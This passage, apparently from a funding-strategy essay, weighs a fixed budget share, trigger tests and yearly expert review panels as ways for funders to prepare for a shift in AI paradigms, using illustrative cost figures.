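With these invented figures, the trigger scheme does better on average than the fixed share unless more than about two thirds of shifts come without warning. Someone who shares Byrnes's view would choose the fixed share. If the first test were met three years later, all the extra money would come too late, and the trigger scheme would do no better than in a shift without warning.

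Most funders will be more comfortable with a yearly expert review. Reviewers can notice something that nobody put on a list, as ARIA's did, and they don't need to define "leading developer". They can also tell a real planner from an imitation that satisfies the wording of a test. But their conclusions depend on their backgrounds, and most available experts built their careers on language models. Without an agreed threshold, reviewers can also find each year's evidence slightly too weak and put off a decision until the shift is obvious.

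A funder could combine the methods by having the panel meet every year, even if no one claims a test has been met. The panel would rerun the matched comparison with current systems, update the prepared proposals and consider an early release. The fixed 5 percent would cover shifts that come without warning, and the tests would limit how long the panel could wait. For a funder with $10 million a year, the yearly meeting and a modest comparison might cost $100,000 to $150,000, or 20 to 30 percent of the $500,000 standing program. That overhead is heavy for one small funder, which is another reason for several funders to share a panel and tests while each decides how much of its own budget to commit.
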